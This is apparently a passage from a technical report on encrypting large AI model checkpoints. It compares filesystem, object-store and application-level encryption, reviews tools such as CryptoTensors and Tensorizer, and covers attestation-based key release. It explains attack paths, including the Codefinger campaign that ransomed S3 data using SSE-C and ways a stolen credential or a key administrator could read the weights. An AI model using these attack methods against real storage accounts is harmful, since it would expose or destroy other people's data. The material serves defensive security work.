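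During a write, the kernel keeps the plaintext in the page cache and encrypts each page into a temporary buffer, called a bounce page, which it sends to the drive. fscrypt lets programs bypass the page cache with O_DIRECT only if their requests are aligned to the filesystem's blocks and the files use inline encryption, which encrypts data on the way to the drive in hardware or a software substitute. Otherwise, the kernel silently uses the page cache.

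fscrypt encrypts file names, but in its edition for Linux 6.18 the Linux kernel documentation lists file sizes, permissions, timestamps and extended attributes among the things it does not protect. For a checkpoint, these say quite a lot. A thousand files of 14 GB each add up to 14 TB, and dividing by 14 bytes gives a model of one trillion parameters. The timestamps show how often the run saves. Even the encrypted names leak a little under the default mode: if two names in a directory share their first 16 bytes, so do their encrypted forms. Checkpoint names, which often differ only in a number at the end, are likely to do this. Another supported mode, AES-256-HCTR2, avoids it.

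ZFS is a filesystem that also manages its own drives. Its encryption is set per dataset, a part of the storage pool with its own settings. ZFS uses the operator's key to encrypt a random master key for each dataset, then derives the keys for the dataset's blocks from that master key. It encrypts file names and permissions but leaves dataset names and file sizes readable. Lustre can use ZFS on its storage servers, where ZFS encryption protects data on stolen drives, but the operator can still read it.

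### Why a loaded key does not separate users

Suppose two teams share a training host and one of them loads the master key for its checkpoints. The kernel can then decrypt those files for any program that opens them, and every reader gets the same plaintext from the page cache. The other team can read a checkpoint without having the key, but only if the file permissions allow it, just as on an unencrypted drive.

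fscrypt could have added a check that each user had supplied the key. Its developers left this out because the check would be more kernel code doing the same job as file permissions. Once the key is in memory, the kernel can decrypt the file whatever the user knows, so only the kernel's correct behavior keeps users apart. An attacker who found a way around its permission checks could probably get around a key check too.

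The kernel records which users added a v2 key, but uses that record only to control the key's removal. If both teams have added the same key, the kernel keeps it until both withdraw it or an administrator forces its removal. Even then, some plaintext can remain in memory. Teams that share a host therefore need separate accounts and strict permissions. Giving each host to one project and loading only that project's key is safer still.

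An attacker with root on the host can read anything that a loaded key opens. Per-file keys do not confine this attacker to the host's own 14 GB shard, because the kernel needs the master key to derive even one file key. If all 1,000 hosts share an encrypted directory on a parallel filesystem, each host has a key that can open all 14 TB of every checkpoint there. Some inline encryption hardware can keep the usable key out of the kernel's memory, so root can read files while the machine is running but cannot copy that key. The documentation associates this hardware mainly with mobile chips.

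### Sending only ciphertext to a parallel filesystem

Lustre uses fscrypt on the training hosts, which are its clients. Whamcloud, a company that develops Lustre, describes the write process in *Lustre Client Encryption* (2019). The shard first enters the host's page cache as plaintext. When the client prepares a network request, it encrypts each page into a bounce page, which it adds to the request. The storage server writes these bytes to its drives unchanged. An encrypted page is always full, even if the plaintext filled only a few bytes of it, so the client must also send the plaintext's true length, which the server can read.

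Lustre's servers never receive a key. Buisson (2020) concludes in *lustre*, a set of design documents for the filesystem's source code, that even an attacker who can read a server's memory cannot get the file contents. Block encryption on the same server would not stop this attacker, because the server's memory would hold both the volume key and the plaintext. Ceph describes the same arrangement for its shared filesystem, CephFS, whose servers do not have the master keys.

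Lustre added encryption of file contents in version 2.14 and of file names in version 2.15. According to *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2024), name encryption is off by default. Unless an administrator turns it on, the storage operator can read each checkpoint's file name, which may include the model's name and training step.

Product descriptions can hide the difference between client-side and server-side encryption, because both can be said to protect data in transit and at rest. Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024) lists both as goals, and its design encrypts data on the client, so the key and the plaintext stay off the servers. AWS's *Data encryption in Amazon FSx for Lustre* describes the same two protections for its managed version of Lustre, but as separate features. One encrypts the connection and the other encrypts the stored data, so the service handles plaintext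 between them.

IBM Storage Scale, formerly called GPFS, also encrypts on the client, but it uses envelope encryption. *IBM Storage Scale* (Gerrard, Bolinches and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in version 5.1.8. When a host creates a shard file, policy rules determine whether to encrypt it and under which master keys. Each encrypted file has its own data key, which the host stores in the file's metadata, encrypted under at least one master key. The host gets master keys from a separate key server, using a certificate to prove its identity. It then keeps them in memory so that it doesn't have to contact the key server for every file.

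Because the key server is outside the storage cluster, the cluster's administrators cannot change its key settings. But the server is also another point of failure. If it goes down, hosts may lose access to their checkpoints, and if the operator loses a master key, the files it protects may be lost permanently. Gerrard and colleagues therefore advise running redundant key servers and backing up the keys.

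Separate keys are particularly useful when several groups share one filesystem. Storage Scale can limit which parts of a filesystem a remote cluster sees, but *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants*, a practitioner's blog post, warns that a rogue client could override this limit because the client software enforces it. If each cluster has a different key, a rogue client could still list other groups' files but not read them.

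Storage Scale's filesystem encryption leaves file names, access times and other attributes unencrypted. IBM's drive-based alternative encrypts these attributes on the drives but sends file data over the network unencrypted. An operator can use both so that the storage servers can't read file contents and someone who steals a drive can't read the file names.

### What happens when someone alters the ciphertext

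dm-crypt and fscrypt usually use XTS, which does not detect tampering. fscrypt has no authenticated mode because its developers found it too difficult to store the extra bytes that such modes produce. Lustre has checksums for data on the network, but these catch only accidental damage, because someone who deliberately changes a file on a server can compute a new checksum.

dm-crypt can detect changes if the administrator adds dm-integrity, a second kernel layer that reserves space for extra bytes with each sector. With AES-GCM, dm-crypt generates a random nonce for every sector it writes and computes a tag, and dm-integrity stores both. *dm-crypt*, a copy of the kernel source with its developers' notes, gives the usual sizes for them, 28 bytes together. At 4,096 bytes per sector, this adds 96 MB to each shard and 9.6 TB to the whole archive. With 512-byte sectors, it would add eight times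 as much.

Writing takes longer too. If the power failed after the drive had stored a sector but before it had stored the new tag, the mismatch would look like tampering. dm-integrity prevents this by writing everything to a journal first and then to its final place. This effectively halves the write speed, according to *dm-integrity* in the ArchWiki, a reference for Linux users. The administrator also has to format the drive for dm-integrity before using it, so any data on an existing volume has to be moved off first.

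NIST also limits AES-GCM with random nonces to 2³² encryptions under one key, to keep the chance of a repeated nonce very low. At 4,096 bytes per sector, that is 17.6 TB. A host in the worked example writes 2.2 TB of checkpoints a day, so a single volume key would reach the limit in eight days. The limit is conservative, because even after 90 days the chance that a given host had repeated a nonce would be only about one in 70 million. But an operator who has to follow NIST's rules would do better with XTS and a separate tag based on the SHA-256 hash function, which dm-crypt also supports.

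Even with tags, an attacker who copied a sector earlier can write the old version back with its original nonce and tag, and dm-crypt will accept it. ZFS native encryption uses authenticated modes and keeps each block's tag in the block that points to it, so a single restored block won't match the current tag. An attacker could still restore an old copy of the entire pool without being detected.

Tampering can also expose future checkpoints. According to its documentation, fscrypt is not guaranteed to keep data confidential if an attacker alters the filesystem while it is offline and an authorized user accesses it later. The attacker could replace the encrypted checkpoint directory with an unencrypted one of the same name, and the next save would go to the drive as plaintext. The kernel refuses to open an unencrypted directory inside an encrypted one, so the attacker would have to replace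 the top encrypted directory.

Buisson repeats the general warning for Lustre, where the storage operator controls the drives and can take the filesystem offline. He does not describe this attack, but it suggests that client-side encryption protects better against an operator who only reads data than against one who also changes it. The training program can guard against a replaced directory by asking the kernel for the directory's encryption policy, which identifies the master key, before each save. The program should refuse to write if the policy is missing or specifies the wrong key.

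## The case for encrypting in the object store

An object store can encrypt data by default, so the training team doesn't have to remember to turn encryption on. Since January 5, 2023, Amazon S3, the object store of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has encrypted every new object automatically, at no extra charge and, according to AWS, with no effect on performance. A training host writes its 14 GB shard and reads it back over an encrypted connection. It doesn't run encryption software or fetch a key when it starts, so the 1,000 hosts need only their storage credentials. By contrast, a self-encrypting drive protects against theft only after someone turns locking on, and fscrypt only after someone loads a key on each host.

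The stronger argument applies to teams that do a little more work and keep their wrapping key in AWS's key management service (KMS). CloudTrail, AWS's central log, then records who used the key. A reader also needs two permissions, one for the stored object and one for the wrapping key, and someone who steals storage credentials may have only the first. An unlocked drive doesn't check for permission to use the key on each read, and neither does Linux once a key is loaded. But the team has to trust the storage operator.

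### Who holds the key

Under every form of server-side encryption, S3's servers have the shard in memory as plaintext during writes and reads. S3 encrypts only the object's data, so the operator can still read the object's name and other metadata. The forms of server-side encryption differ in who can supply the key.

| Form, with AWS's abbreviation | What AWS keeps between requests | What a reader needs |
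| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider-held keys (SSE-S3) | Ciphertext, wrapped data key, and a root key that AWS controls | Permission to read the object |
| Keys in a key management service (SSE-KMS) | Ciphertext, wrapped data key and, usually, the wrapping key | Permission to read the object and to use the wrapping key |
| Keys sent with each request (SSE-C) | Ciphertext, but no usable key | Permission to read the object, and the key itself |
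| Two-layer encryption (DSSE-KMS) | Ciphertext encrypted twice, with the means to decrypt both layers | Same as for SSE-KMS |

By default, the provider holds the keys. When a shard arrives, S3 applies envelope encryption with its own root key, as AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default* describes. On a read, S3 checks that the caller may read the object, recovers the data key and returns the plaintext.

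SSE-KMS is also envelope encryption, but the wrapping key is in KMS, and S3 rather than the training host requests the data keys. On a write, KMS generates a data key for S3 only if the caller has permission to use the wrapping key. On a read, S3 sends KMS the wrapped key stored with the shard, and KMS unwraps it only if the caller has permission to decrypt with the wrapping key. S3 removes the plain data key from memory as soon as possible after use. By default, S3 includes the object's full name in these requests, and the name appears in the log. KMS ties the wrapped key to that name cryptographically, so the key won't unwrap if someone attaches it to a different object.

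A customer can keep the wrapping key in an external key store, outside AWS. Disconnecting that store stops S3 from unwrapping more data keys, which gives the customer some power over the provider. But for every request the store approves, S3 still receives the plain data key and handles the plaintext. The customer is also responsible for keeping the store available.

With SSE-C, the host generates a 256-bit key and includes it in the upload request. S3 encrypts the shard and then discards the key, so every later read must include the same key. AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* warns that a customer who loses the key loses the object. The customer also has to record which key belongs to which object.

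Between requests, AWS has no key that can decrypt an SSE-C shard. During a request, however, the server holds both the key and the plaintext in memory, and a malicious operator could copy either. The team therefore does nearly all the key management that encrypting before upload would require, without getting the same protection from the operator. AWS's *Advanced notice* argues that SSE-C has had no practical security benefit since KMS launched in November 2014. This slightly overstates the case, because with SSE-KMS, AWS normally stores the wrapping key, but the difference is small for a customer who already trusts S3's servers with plaintext.

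Two-layer encryption uses a data key from KMS for the first layer and a key that S3 manages for the second. AWS's *Amazon S3 announces dual-layer server-side encryption for compliance workloads* (2023) presents it as a way to meet US National Security Agency guidance that calls for two layers. The announcement also says that customers control the data keys for both layers, which seems to conflict with the current documentation, where S3 manages the second key. A second layer helps if one layer has a flaw or its key leaks. It doesn't protect data from the operator, because S3 applies both layers after it receives the plaintext. AWS also lists higher charges and slightly higher latency, so a team that isn't required to use two layers probably has little reason to do so.

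Google Cloud Storage and Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage also encrypt by default, and both have long offered counterparts to the first three forms. Google calls the third form customer-supplied keys, and Azure calls it customer-provided keys. Azure can add a second layer of encryption for a whole storage account or a defined part of one. The provider's servers handle plaintext in all of these cases as well.

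### When a stolen credential is not enough

Suppose the example's checkpoints are in one S3 bucket (a named container for objects). The training hosts use a role (an identity with its own permissions) that can read and write the bucket. A monitoring tool has a different role. The tool only needs to count files and add up their sizes, but someone gave it permission to read every object because that was quicker to set up. A thief finds the tool's credentials in a log file and uses them to request the first shard of the latest checkpoint.

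When the provider holds the keys, encryption doesn't stop a thief who has a valid credential with permission to read the objects. S3 decrypts the first shard and sends the thief 14 GB of plaintext, and another 999 requests complete the checkpoint.

Now suppose the team has created its own wrapping key in KMS and lets only the training role use it. The thief's request still passes the bucket's check, but S3 needs KMS to decrypt the shard, and KMS denies the request because the monitoring role has no permission to use the key. S3 then returns an error rather than the ciphertext, so the thief has nothing to try to decrypt later.

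| Credential stolen from | Provider-held keys | Default KMS key | Team's own KMS key | Keys sent with each request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring tool | Read succeeds | Read succeeds | Read fails | Read fails |
| Training host | Read succeeds | Read succeeds | Read succeeds | Read fails unless the thief also has the shard's key |

It is easy to use the default KMS key by mistake. If a team selects SSE-KMS without choosing a key, S3 uses one that AWS manages. That key's policy lets any identity in the account with permission to use S3 decrypt objects through S3, so the monitoring role passes the second check automatically. The team gets a log of key use, but almost no extra protection against a stolen credential from its own account.

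AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* describes a stricter setup with three roles. One manages the bucket, another manages the wrapping key, and the third can use both but manage neither. If the bucket's administrators mistakenly give someone access to it, that person still can't read the objects. A rule on the bucket also rejects any upload that doesn't specify the right wrapping key, though it doesn't affect existing objects.

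This separation is weaker than it appears because, as AWS warns, key administrators can change the key's policy to give themselves permission to use it. A thief with one credential to administer the key and another to read the bucket can therefore change the policy and then read the weights.

Key permissions are also a poor way to separate hosts that only write checkpoints from hosts that read them. S3 accepts at most 5 GB in a single upload request, so a 14 GB shard must be uploaded in parts, and AWS requires decrypt permission for multipart uploads. A team that wants write-only hosts has to withhold permission to read the bucket instead.

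### When 1,000 hosts restart together

By default, S3 contacts KMS for every request that involves an SSE-KMS object. Programs that download large objects quickly usually split them into pieces and fetch many at once. At 16 MiB per piece, each shard takes 835 requests, so loading the whole checkpoint during a restart generates 835,000 key requests. If each host fetched its shard in one request, there would be only 1,000.

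KMS limits how many requests each account can make per second in each region and rejects the excess. The default limits in AWS's *Request quotas* give these minimum times for the example's restart:

| Location of the wrapping key | Requests per second | Minimum time for 835,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Virginia, Oregon or Ireland | 100,000 | 8 seconds |
| Ohio, Singapore, Sydney, Tokyo, Frankfurt or London | 20,000 | 42 seconds |
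| Other regions | 10,000 | 84 seconds |
| External key store | 1,800 | Almost 8 minutes |

At 200 GB/s, the hosts could download all 14 TB in 70 seconds. In a region with the lowest limit, KMS would therefore delay the restart slightly even at its full permitted rate, and an external key store would delay it badly. Hosts retry rejected requests, which adds to the load, and every other service that uses KMS in the same account and region shares the same limit. AWS can raise the regional limits on request, but it lists the limit for external key stores as fixed. Older guides may understate the regional limits because AWS (2024) doubled the defaults in July of that year, and one S3 example on the quota page still uses lower figures.

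Saving a checkpoint creates the same load if the hosts upload it in pieces of that size. At 155 checkpoints a day, the cluster would make about 130 million key requests daily, and AWS charges for them.

S3 Bucket Keys address this problem. KMS issues a bucket-level key, which S3 keeps for a limited time and uses to create a separate data key for each new object without contacting KMS again. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* claims savings of up to 99 percent on KMS request costs. A training cluster should benefit, because its hosts read many objects written at about the same time. S3 fetches the bucket-level key at least once per requester, and according to AWS, sessions of one role can share a key if their permissions match. A restart might therefore need only a few key requests if all 1,000 hosts use the same role, but it needs at least 1,000 if each host has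 its own, which is still well within the limits.

The thief with the monitoring role gains nothing from this, because S3 treats each role as a different requester and KMS must approve each one separately. But once KMS has approved a role, later requests that use the cached key skip the check against the key's policy. If a team discovers that a training credential has been stolen and revokes the credential's permission to use the wrapping key, the thief may still be able to read data until S3 discards the cached key. The team should revoke the credential's access to the bucket at the same time.

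Bucket-level keys also make the KMS log of key use less informative, because it contains far fewer events and names the bucket instead of the object. Someone could copy a whole checkpoint and leave only a few entries in that log. CloudTrail can record each read of an S3 object, so a team that uses bucket-level keys should turn on that logging. The savings apply only to objects written after the team enables bucket-level keys, and two-layer encryption does not support them.

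### The ransomware campaign of January 2025

AWS cannot recover a customer's SSE-C key by design, and attackers have used this to hold data for ransom. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), a report by the anti-ransomware vendor Halcyon, describes a group Halcyon named Codefinger and identifies two victims. The attackers obtained AWS credentials, some of which their owners had exposed publicly, that could read and write S3 objects. They then had S3 encrypt the victims' objects with a key that only the attackers knew. S3 discarded the key as designed, and CloudTrail kept only a keyed hash, from which nobody can recover the key. The attackers set the objects to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note.

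The campaign did not exploit a flaw in S3. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* confirms the method and describes many copy operations that overwrote objects with newly encrypted versions. AWS added automatic defenses and reports that they stopped a high percentage of attempts, without giving a figure. It also concedes that it cannot reliably tell an attacker with valid credentials from the customer.

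A separate wrapping key would have blocked this method if the stolen credential had no permission to use that key, because S3 must decrypt an object before re-encrypting it under another key. The thief could still have overwritten the checkpoints with junk, and only another copy protects against that.

Halcyon knew of no way to recover the data without paying. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) makes an exception for victims who had turned on versioning, which keeps an object's earlier versions when someone overwrites or deletes it. Versioning is expensive for a bucket that receives 2.2 PB of checkpoints a day and soon deletes most of them. Keeping deleted versions for a week would take about 15 PB, more than ten times the size of the archive. It would probably make more sense to copy a few important checkpoints to a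 bucket in a different AWS account, which the stolen credentials can't reach.

In November 2025, AWS added an S3 bucket setting that blocks new SSE-C uploads, and in April 2026 it began applying that setting automatically. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* says that the block now covers new general purpose buckets everywhere except the Bahrain and UAE regions. AWS also applied it to existing buckets, but only in accounts that had no SSE-C objects. Exempting the other accounts spares customers who rely on SSE-C, but it presumably also leaves the existing buckets of past victims without the block if they still hold objects encrypted by the attackers. AWS said the new default was meant to simplify customers' choices and did not mention ransomware.

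The block is only a default, and anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can lift it. Training hosts don't need that permission. A thief might also try the same attack with a KMS wrapping key from another AWS account, which would work if the stolen credential is allowed to use outside keys. The bucket rule that accepts only the team's own wrapping key stops both methods, as long as the thief cannot change the rule.

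## The case for encrypting in the training application

When the training program encrypts a checkpoint before writing it, the page cache, the local drive, the network and the storage servers receive only ciphertext. A neighboring host that keeps a spare copy in memory also receives only ciphertext, if the program encrypts that copy too. The storage operator has neither the plaintext weights nor a usable key. Someone who steals a storage credential can download the whole archive but can't read it.

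Encryption applied by the training program also stays with the file when someone copies it. The shard remains ciphertext on any drive and in any backup until software with the key decrypts it, whereas a shard copied out of an fscrypt directory or an S3 bucket arrives as plaintext. If each run has its own wrapping key, permission to read one run's checkpoints gives no access to another's, even in the same bucket.

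Encrypting in the training application lets hosts save checkpoints without being able to read old ones. S3 requires decrypt permission for multipart uploads under a KMS key, but a host that encrypts its own shard only needs permission to wrap a data key. An attacker with root on that host can take the part of the model in its memory but can't read the archive of old checkpoints. With fscrypt, the master key would let the attacker read the archive too. Encrypting in the application protects less during a restart, when hosts need permission to unwrap keys.

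Finally, the training program can reject anything other than the specific checkpoint shard it is loading, whereas a disk driver has only a sector number to identify the data.

### Encrypting one shard

With 1 MiB chunks, one host would save its 14 GB shard like this:

1. The program serializes the shard, which means laying out its tensors (arrays of numbers, such as one layer's weights) as a single run of bytes. It also builds an index of each tensor's name, shape, number format and position.
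2. It generates a random data key K and has the key management service wrap it under the run's wrapping key.
3. It cuts the bytes into 13,352 chunks, the last one shorter than the rest.
4. It encrypts each chunk with AES-GCM under K. Along with chunk number i, it gives the cipher a short description of where the chunk belongs, called the authenticated context:

   context = model ‖ attempt ‖ step ‖ shard ‖ i ‖ number of chunks

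(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(K, nonce, chunk, context)
5. It writes a header containing the wrapped key, the chunk size and the index, followed by the ciphertext and tags. Then it erases K from memory.

The tag depends on the context, but the context is not part of the ciphertext and need not be stored in the file. When a host loads the shard, it builds the context from what it intends to load, recomputes each tag and uses a chunk only if the tags match. Including the total number of chunks in the context lets the host detect a truncated file. Each field needs a fixed length because otherwise shard 1, chunk 23 could produce the same bytes as shard 12, chunk 3.

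Since K is new for every shard, the chunk number can also serve as the nonce. But if a save fails and the program retries it with newer weights, it must generate a new K to avoid repeating a nonce under the same key. The index also needs protection, because an attacker who edited it could make the program load one tensor in place of another. The program can encrypt the index as an extra chunk, or sign it if other tools have to read it.

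### Swapped chunks and old checkpoints

If the storage operator swaps chunks 7 and 9 of shard 412, the host reads chunk 9 where it expects chunk 7. The tag it computes for chunk 7 doesn't match the stored tag, which was made for chunk 9, so loading stops. With AES-XTS, the host would have decrypted the swapped chunks to garbage without an error.

Replacing a whole shard is a more dangerous attack. The wrapped key is in the shard's header, so if the operator replaces shard 412 from step 50,000 with the one from step 40,000, the old data key comes with it. Without a context, the key service would unwrap that key, every tag would match, and a thousandth of the training state would be 10,000 steps out of date. With the context, the first chunk fails, because the host expects step 50,000 and the tag covers step 40,000. The host must get the step number from its own restart instructions, because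 the old shard would pass if the host took the number from the file's header.

Cryptomator, which encrypts files before they go to cloud storage, already uses this technique. According to Cryptomator's *Vault Cryptography*, the program encrypts chunks of up to 32 KiB with AES-GCM, and each chunk's context includes the chunk number and a random value from the file's header, which together identify the file and the chunk's position in it. A training program must also include the training step in the context, because it writes a new version of the same shard every few minutes.

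A restarting job cannot use the context to detect that a newer checkpoint is missing. If the operator hides the last ten checkpoints and the job requests the latest from the store, it gets a genuine older checkpoint with valid tags. At 155 checkpoints a day, the run loses about an hour and a half of work on 1,000 hosts, and the operator can repeat this at the next restart.

Preventing this requires a trusted record of the latest step, kept where the storage operator can't change it, such as in the job scheduler's database. The record needs only the run, the attempt, the step and one hash computed over all 1,000 shard headers. A coordinator should update it only after every host has finished writing, so that if the cluster crashes before then, the record still points to the previous complete checkpoint. The team can use the record to detect a missing checkpoint but not to restore it, so they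 still need a second copy of the checkpoint somewhere else.

Teams sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong. If a run returns to step 40,000 and reaches step 50,000 again, two different checkpoints have the same step number, and only the attempt number distinguishes them.

### Restarting on fewer hosts

Suppose 200 hosts are out of service and the team restarts on the other 800. If these hosts divide the training state evenly and in order, each must load 17.5 GB from two of the old shards. If one tag covered a whole shard, each host would have to read all 28 GB to verify its 17.5 GB, and the cluster would read 22.4 TB instead of 14 TB. With 1 MiB chunks, a host reads only the chunks that overlap its part. Because the chunks are equal in size, it can calculate where each one starts and fetch it directly.

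Tensors don't always divide so neatly. A matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 bf16 weights takes up 512 MiB. If a program stores it row by row, each row is 32 KiB long and each chunk contains 32 rows. If eight accelerators then split the matrix by columns, each needs a 4 KiB piece of every row, so it must decrypt every chunk, 512 MiB in all, to get its 64 MiB. One host can instead decrypt the matrix once and send the pieces to the others, or the program can store the matrix in blocks that match the likely splits. Reading millions of 4 KiB pieces from remote storage is slow even without encryption, so a well-designed checkpoint format probably avoids such reads already.

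Encryption adds a few requirements. Each tensor should start on a chunk boundary, so that a host loading one tensor doesn't have to decrypt part of another. The context must contain the old shard's number, whichever host reads the shard. The key service can't permanently tie a shard's key to the host that wrote it, because a different host may need the key after a restart.

### CryptoTensors and its test results

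*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that does much of this. The format extends Safetensors, a widely used format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position, and the raw numbers follow. A program can therefore load one tensor without reading the others.

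CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with AES-GCM under its own random data key, and a master key wraps the data keys. The wrapped keys, nonces and tags add about 0.25 KB per tensor to the header. The tensors keep their length and position, so existing tools can still find them. The header remains readable, which reveals the model's architecture, but a digital signature protects the header from changes.

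The header can also contain access rules. The loading program checks some of them on the user's machine, and a remote key broker checks others before it releases the master key. The local rules restrain only honest users, since anyone who has the master key can alter the loading program. Releasing the master key is also a weakness, because a host that has opened one file can open every other file under that key. A team should therefore have at least a separate master key for each run.

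Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their server had 512 GB of memory and stored the files on a 7,200 rpm hard disk. They ran each benchmark 20 times and averaged the results. PyTorch and NumPy are libraries for working with tensors, and Transformers and vLLM are programs for running finished models. The times below are for the largest model, which has about 65 GB of weights.

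| Operation | Plain Safetensors | Encrypted CryptoTensors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save to a file from PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Save to a file from NumPy | 76.0 s | 139.1 s |
| Load into PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95.3 s |
| Load into NumPy | 41.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Load into Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| Load into vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

The loading times can't have depended much on the hard disk. A disk of that type reads roughly 0.25 GB/s, so 65 GB should take more than four minutes, yet PyTorch loaded the plain file in 1.6 seconds. The file must already have been in the page cache, so the sixtyfold slowdown on PyTorch measures decryption against reading from memory. The ratio would be much smaller if storage were slow enough to dominate both times.

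The cipher accounts for little of the extra time. Loading one encrypted tensor of about 300 MiB into PyTorch took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds, copying the encrypted data took 0.19, and turning the result into a Python object took 0.17. When the researchers saved the same tensor, copying took 78 percent of the added time and encryption took 22 percent. Better code should be able to remove most of the copying.

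Some of the paper's averages look better than its detailed results. Zhu and colleagues report that encryption made saving about 62 percent slower, but that figure combines saving to a file with saving to memory. For the two largest models, saving to a file took 81 to 96 percent longer. They report an average slowdown in vLLM of about eight times, but their measurements range from six to 20 times. Once a model had loaded, it generated text about as fast as before.

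Memory could be a bigger problem for training. While saving to a file, the prototype kept a complete encrypted copy of the model in memory, which would take another 14 GB on each host in the example. Loading into PyTorch needed about three times the usual memory. The tests covered only finished models on one server, and nobody seems to have tested the format with optimizer state or with 1,000 hosts writing at once.

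A user can save time by encrypting only some of the tensors. Encrypting 10 percent of them made saving about 5 percent slower. Zhu and colleagues suggest this for models that are only partly proprietary, but they didn't test what an attacker could do with the unencrypted tensors. A company that trained the whole model itself has little reason to leave 90 percent of it readable.

CryptoTensors (2026), an open-source package based on the paper, had a new release on March 2. Its documentation describes a second version of the format that splits tensors into chunks of, for example, 2 MiB. It also says newer Python versions can use decrypted data without copying it again, which should remove one of the delays in the tests. One passage in the documentation says the master key encrypts the entire header, but the format description shows a readable header, as in the paper.

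The source code of CryptoTensors 0.2.3 leaves the authenticated context empty and instead adds the chunk number to a starting nonce, so a swapped chunk still fails to decrypt. Separate keys prevent swaps between tensors. But replacing the whole file with an older one would go undetected, because the older file has its own valid signature. A training program can fix this by recording the model, attempt, step and shard in the header before signing, then checking them against its restart instructions when it loads the file.

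### Tensorizer and the Graphcore prototype

Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, is a simpler tool that packs a model into one file and streams it to a GPU. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* shows that files encrypted with the tool work with existing software. According to CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* documentation, the tool encrypts each chunk separately with a variant of XSalsa20-Poly1305, an authenticated cipher, and spreads the work over several processor cores.

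CoreWeave warns that this protects only the weights. Tensor names, shapes and number formats are readable, and an attacker can change them. The loading program also can't detect reordered chunks or chunks missing from the end, because each tag covers a chunk's contents but not its position in the file. Tensorizer therefore keeps a model's weights secret from someone who copies the file, but it is a poor defense against a storage operator who alters it.

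The sample code for CoreWeave's *tensorizer* package saves the random key as an ordinary file in the same directory as the model. That is fine for a demonstration, but a team that copies the code into a training script will store the key next to the weights.

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an older research design that handled the position of each piece much more carefully. The design added encryption circuits to an AI accelerator made by Graphcore. Data leave the chip as ciphertext, so even the host's memory never contains readable weights. An ordinary training program can't offer this protection, because it encrypts in host memory.

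The Graphcore chip divides a checkpoint into frames of up to 1 kB, each with a 16-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag. The nonces and tags take up at least 3 percent of the file, a thousand times the share they would take with 1 MiB chunks. Each nonce encodes the checkpoint number, the chip, the part of the chip, the frame number and a counter that goes up each time the job resumes. The counter serves the same purpose as the attempt number in the context above. On loading, the chip compares every nonce with the one it expects and stops if any differs.

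Vaswani and colleagues did not try to guarantee that a job resumes from its latest checkpoint, because this would have required trusted storage outside the chip. They also hadn't yet implemented secure resumption, so they tested writing encrypted checkpoints but not restoring them. The prototype used one chip on a development board to train small image-recognition models. Protection added about 3 percent to the training time of the largest model, which is encouraging but weak evidence of the overhead on a cluster of 1,000 hosts.

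### Releasing a key only to approved software

A key service normally checks only which account a request comes from. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this check for Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to the machines in a cluster. An attacker who runs a modified training program under the right account therefore gets the key.

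Attestation lets the broker check the software too. The processor runs the program in a protected area of memory that the host's administrator can't read. The processor also computes a hash of the program, called a measurement, and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The broker releases the data key only if the signature is valid and the measurement is on its approved list. The Graphcore design released its keys this way.

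In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange:

1. The program asks the key broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The processor signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the program's measurement and a public key for delivery. The GPU does the same if the model's owner requires it.
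3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the owner's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this running program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

OPAQUE designed the standard for companies that send their models to customers' machines. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique gives the example of a business that runs a model on its own servers to search internal records, while the model's developer wants only approved software to use the weights. A training team could use the same exchange after a crash, requiring each host to prove what it is running before it receives the keys to its shards.

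The public evidence for the standard is thin so far. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But the downloadable demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary Python process, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. A test suite of 91 checks passes, but it also relies on artificial certificates and skips the GPU's cryptographic verification. Help Net Security concludes that a pass confirms the logic of the code, and that builders must test the hardware separately on the machine they plan to use.

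OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This suggests the results are reproducible, but because both builds came from the same software, it does not show that another company could implement the standard from its description and get a compatible result. Siddique's own article has a section on why an open format needs independent implementations.

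A more basic limit of attestation is that the broker can't distinguish genuine signatures from those of an attacker who has extracted a processor's signing key. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this type of hardware, and OPAQUE acknowledges them. An approved program may also contain a bug that leaks the weights, and its measurement will still match. Withdrawing approval stops future key requests but doesn't remove a key or plaintext that a host already has in memory.

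### What the team takes on

The most practical objection is that every tool that reads weights has to change, including the training program, test scripts, the converters that prepare the model for users, and any notebook in which a researcher inspects a layer. CryptoTensors offers a replacement for the Safetensors package under the same name, so programs that use Safetensors can open encrypted files without code changes. Programs that read other checkpoint formats still need work. If working with encrypted files is too awkward, people will save decrypted copies, which the storage operator can read. Encrypted files also don't compress, so a team that wants compression has to compress before encrypting.

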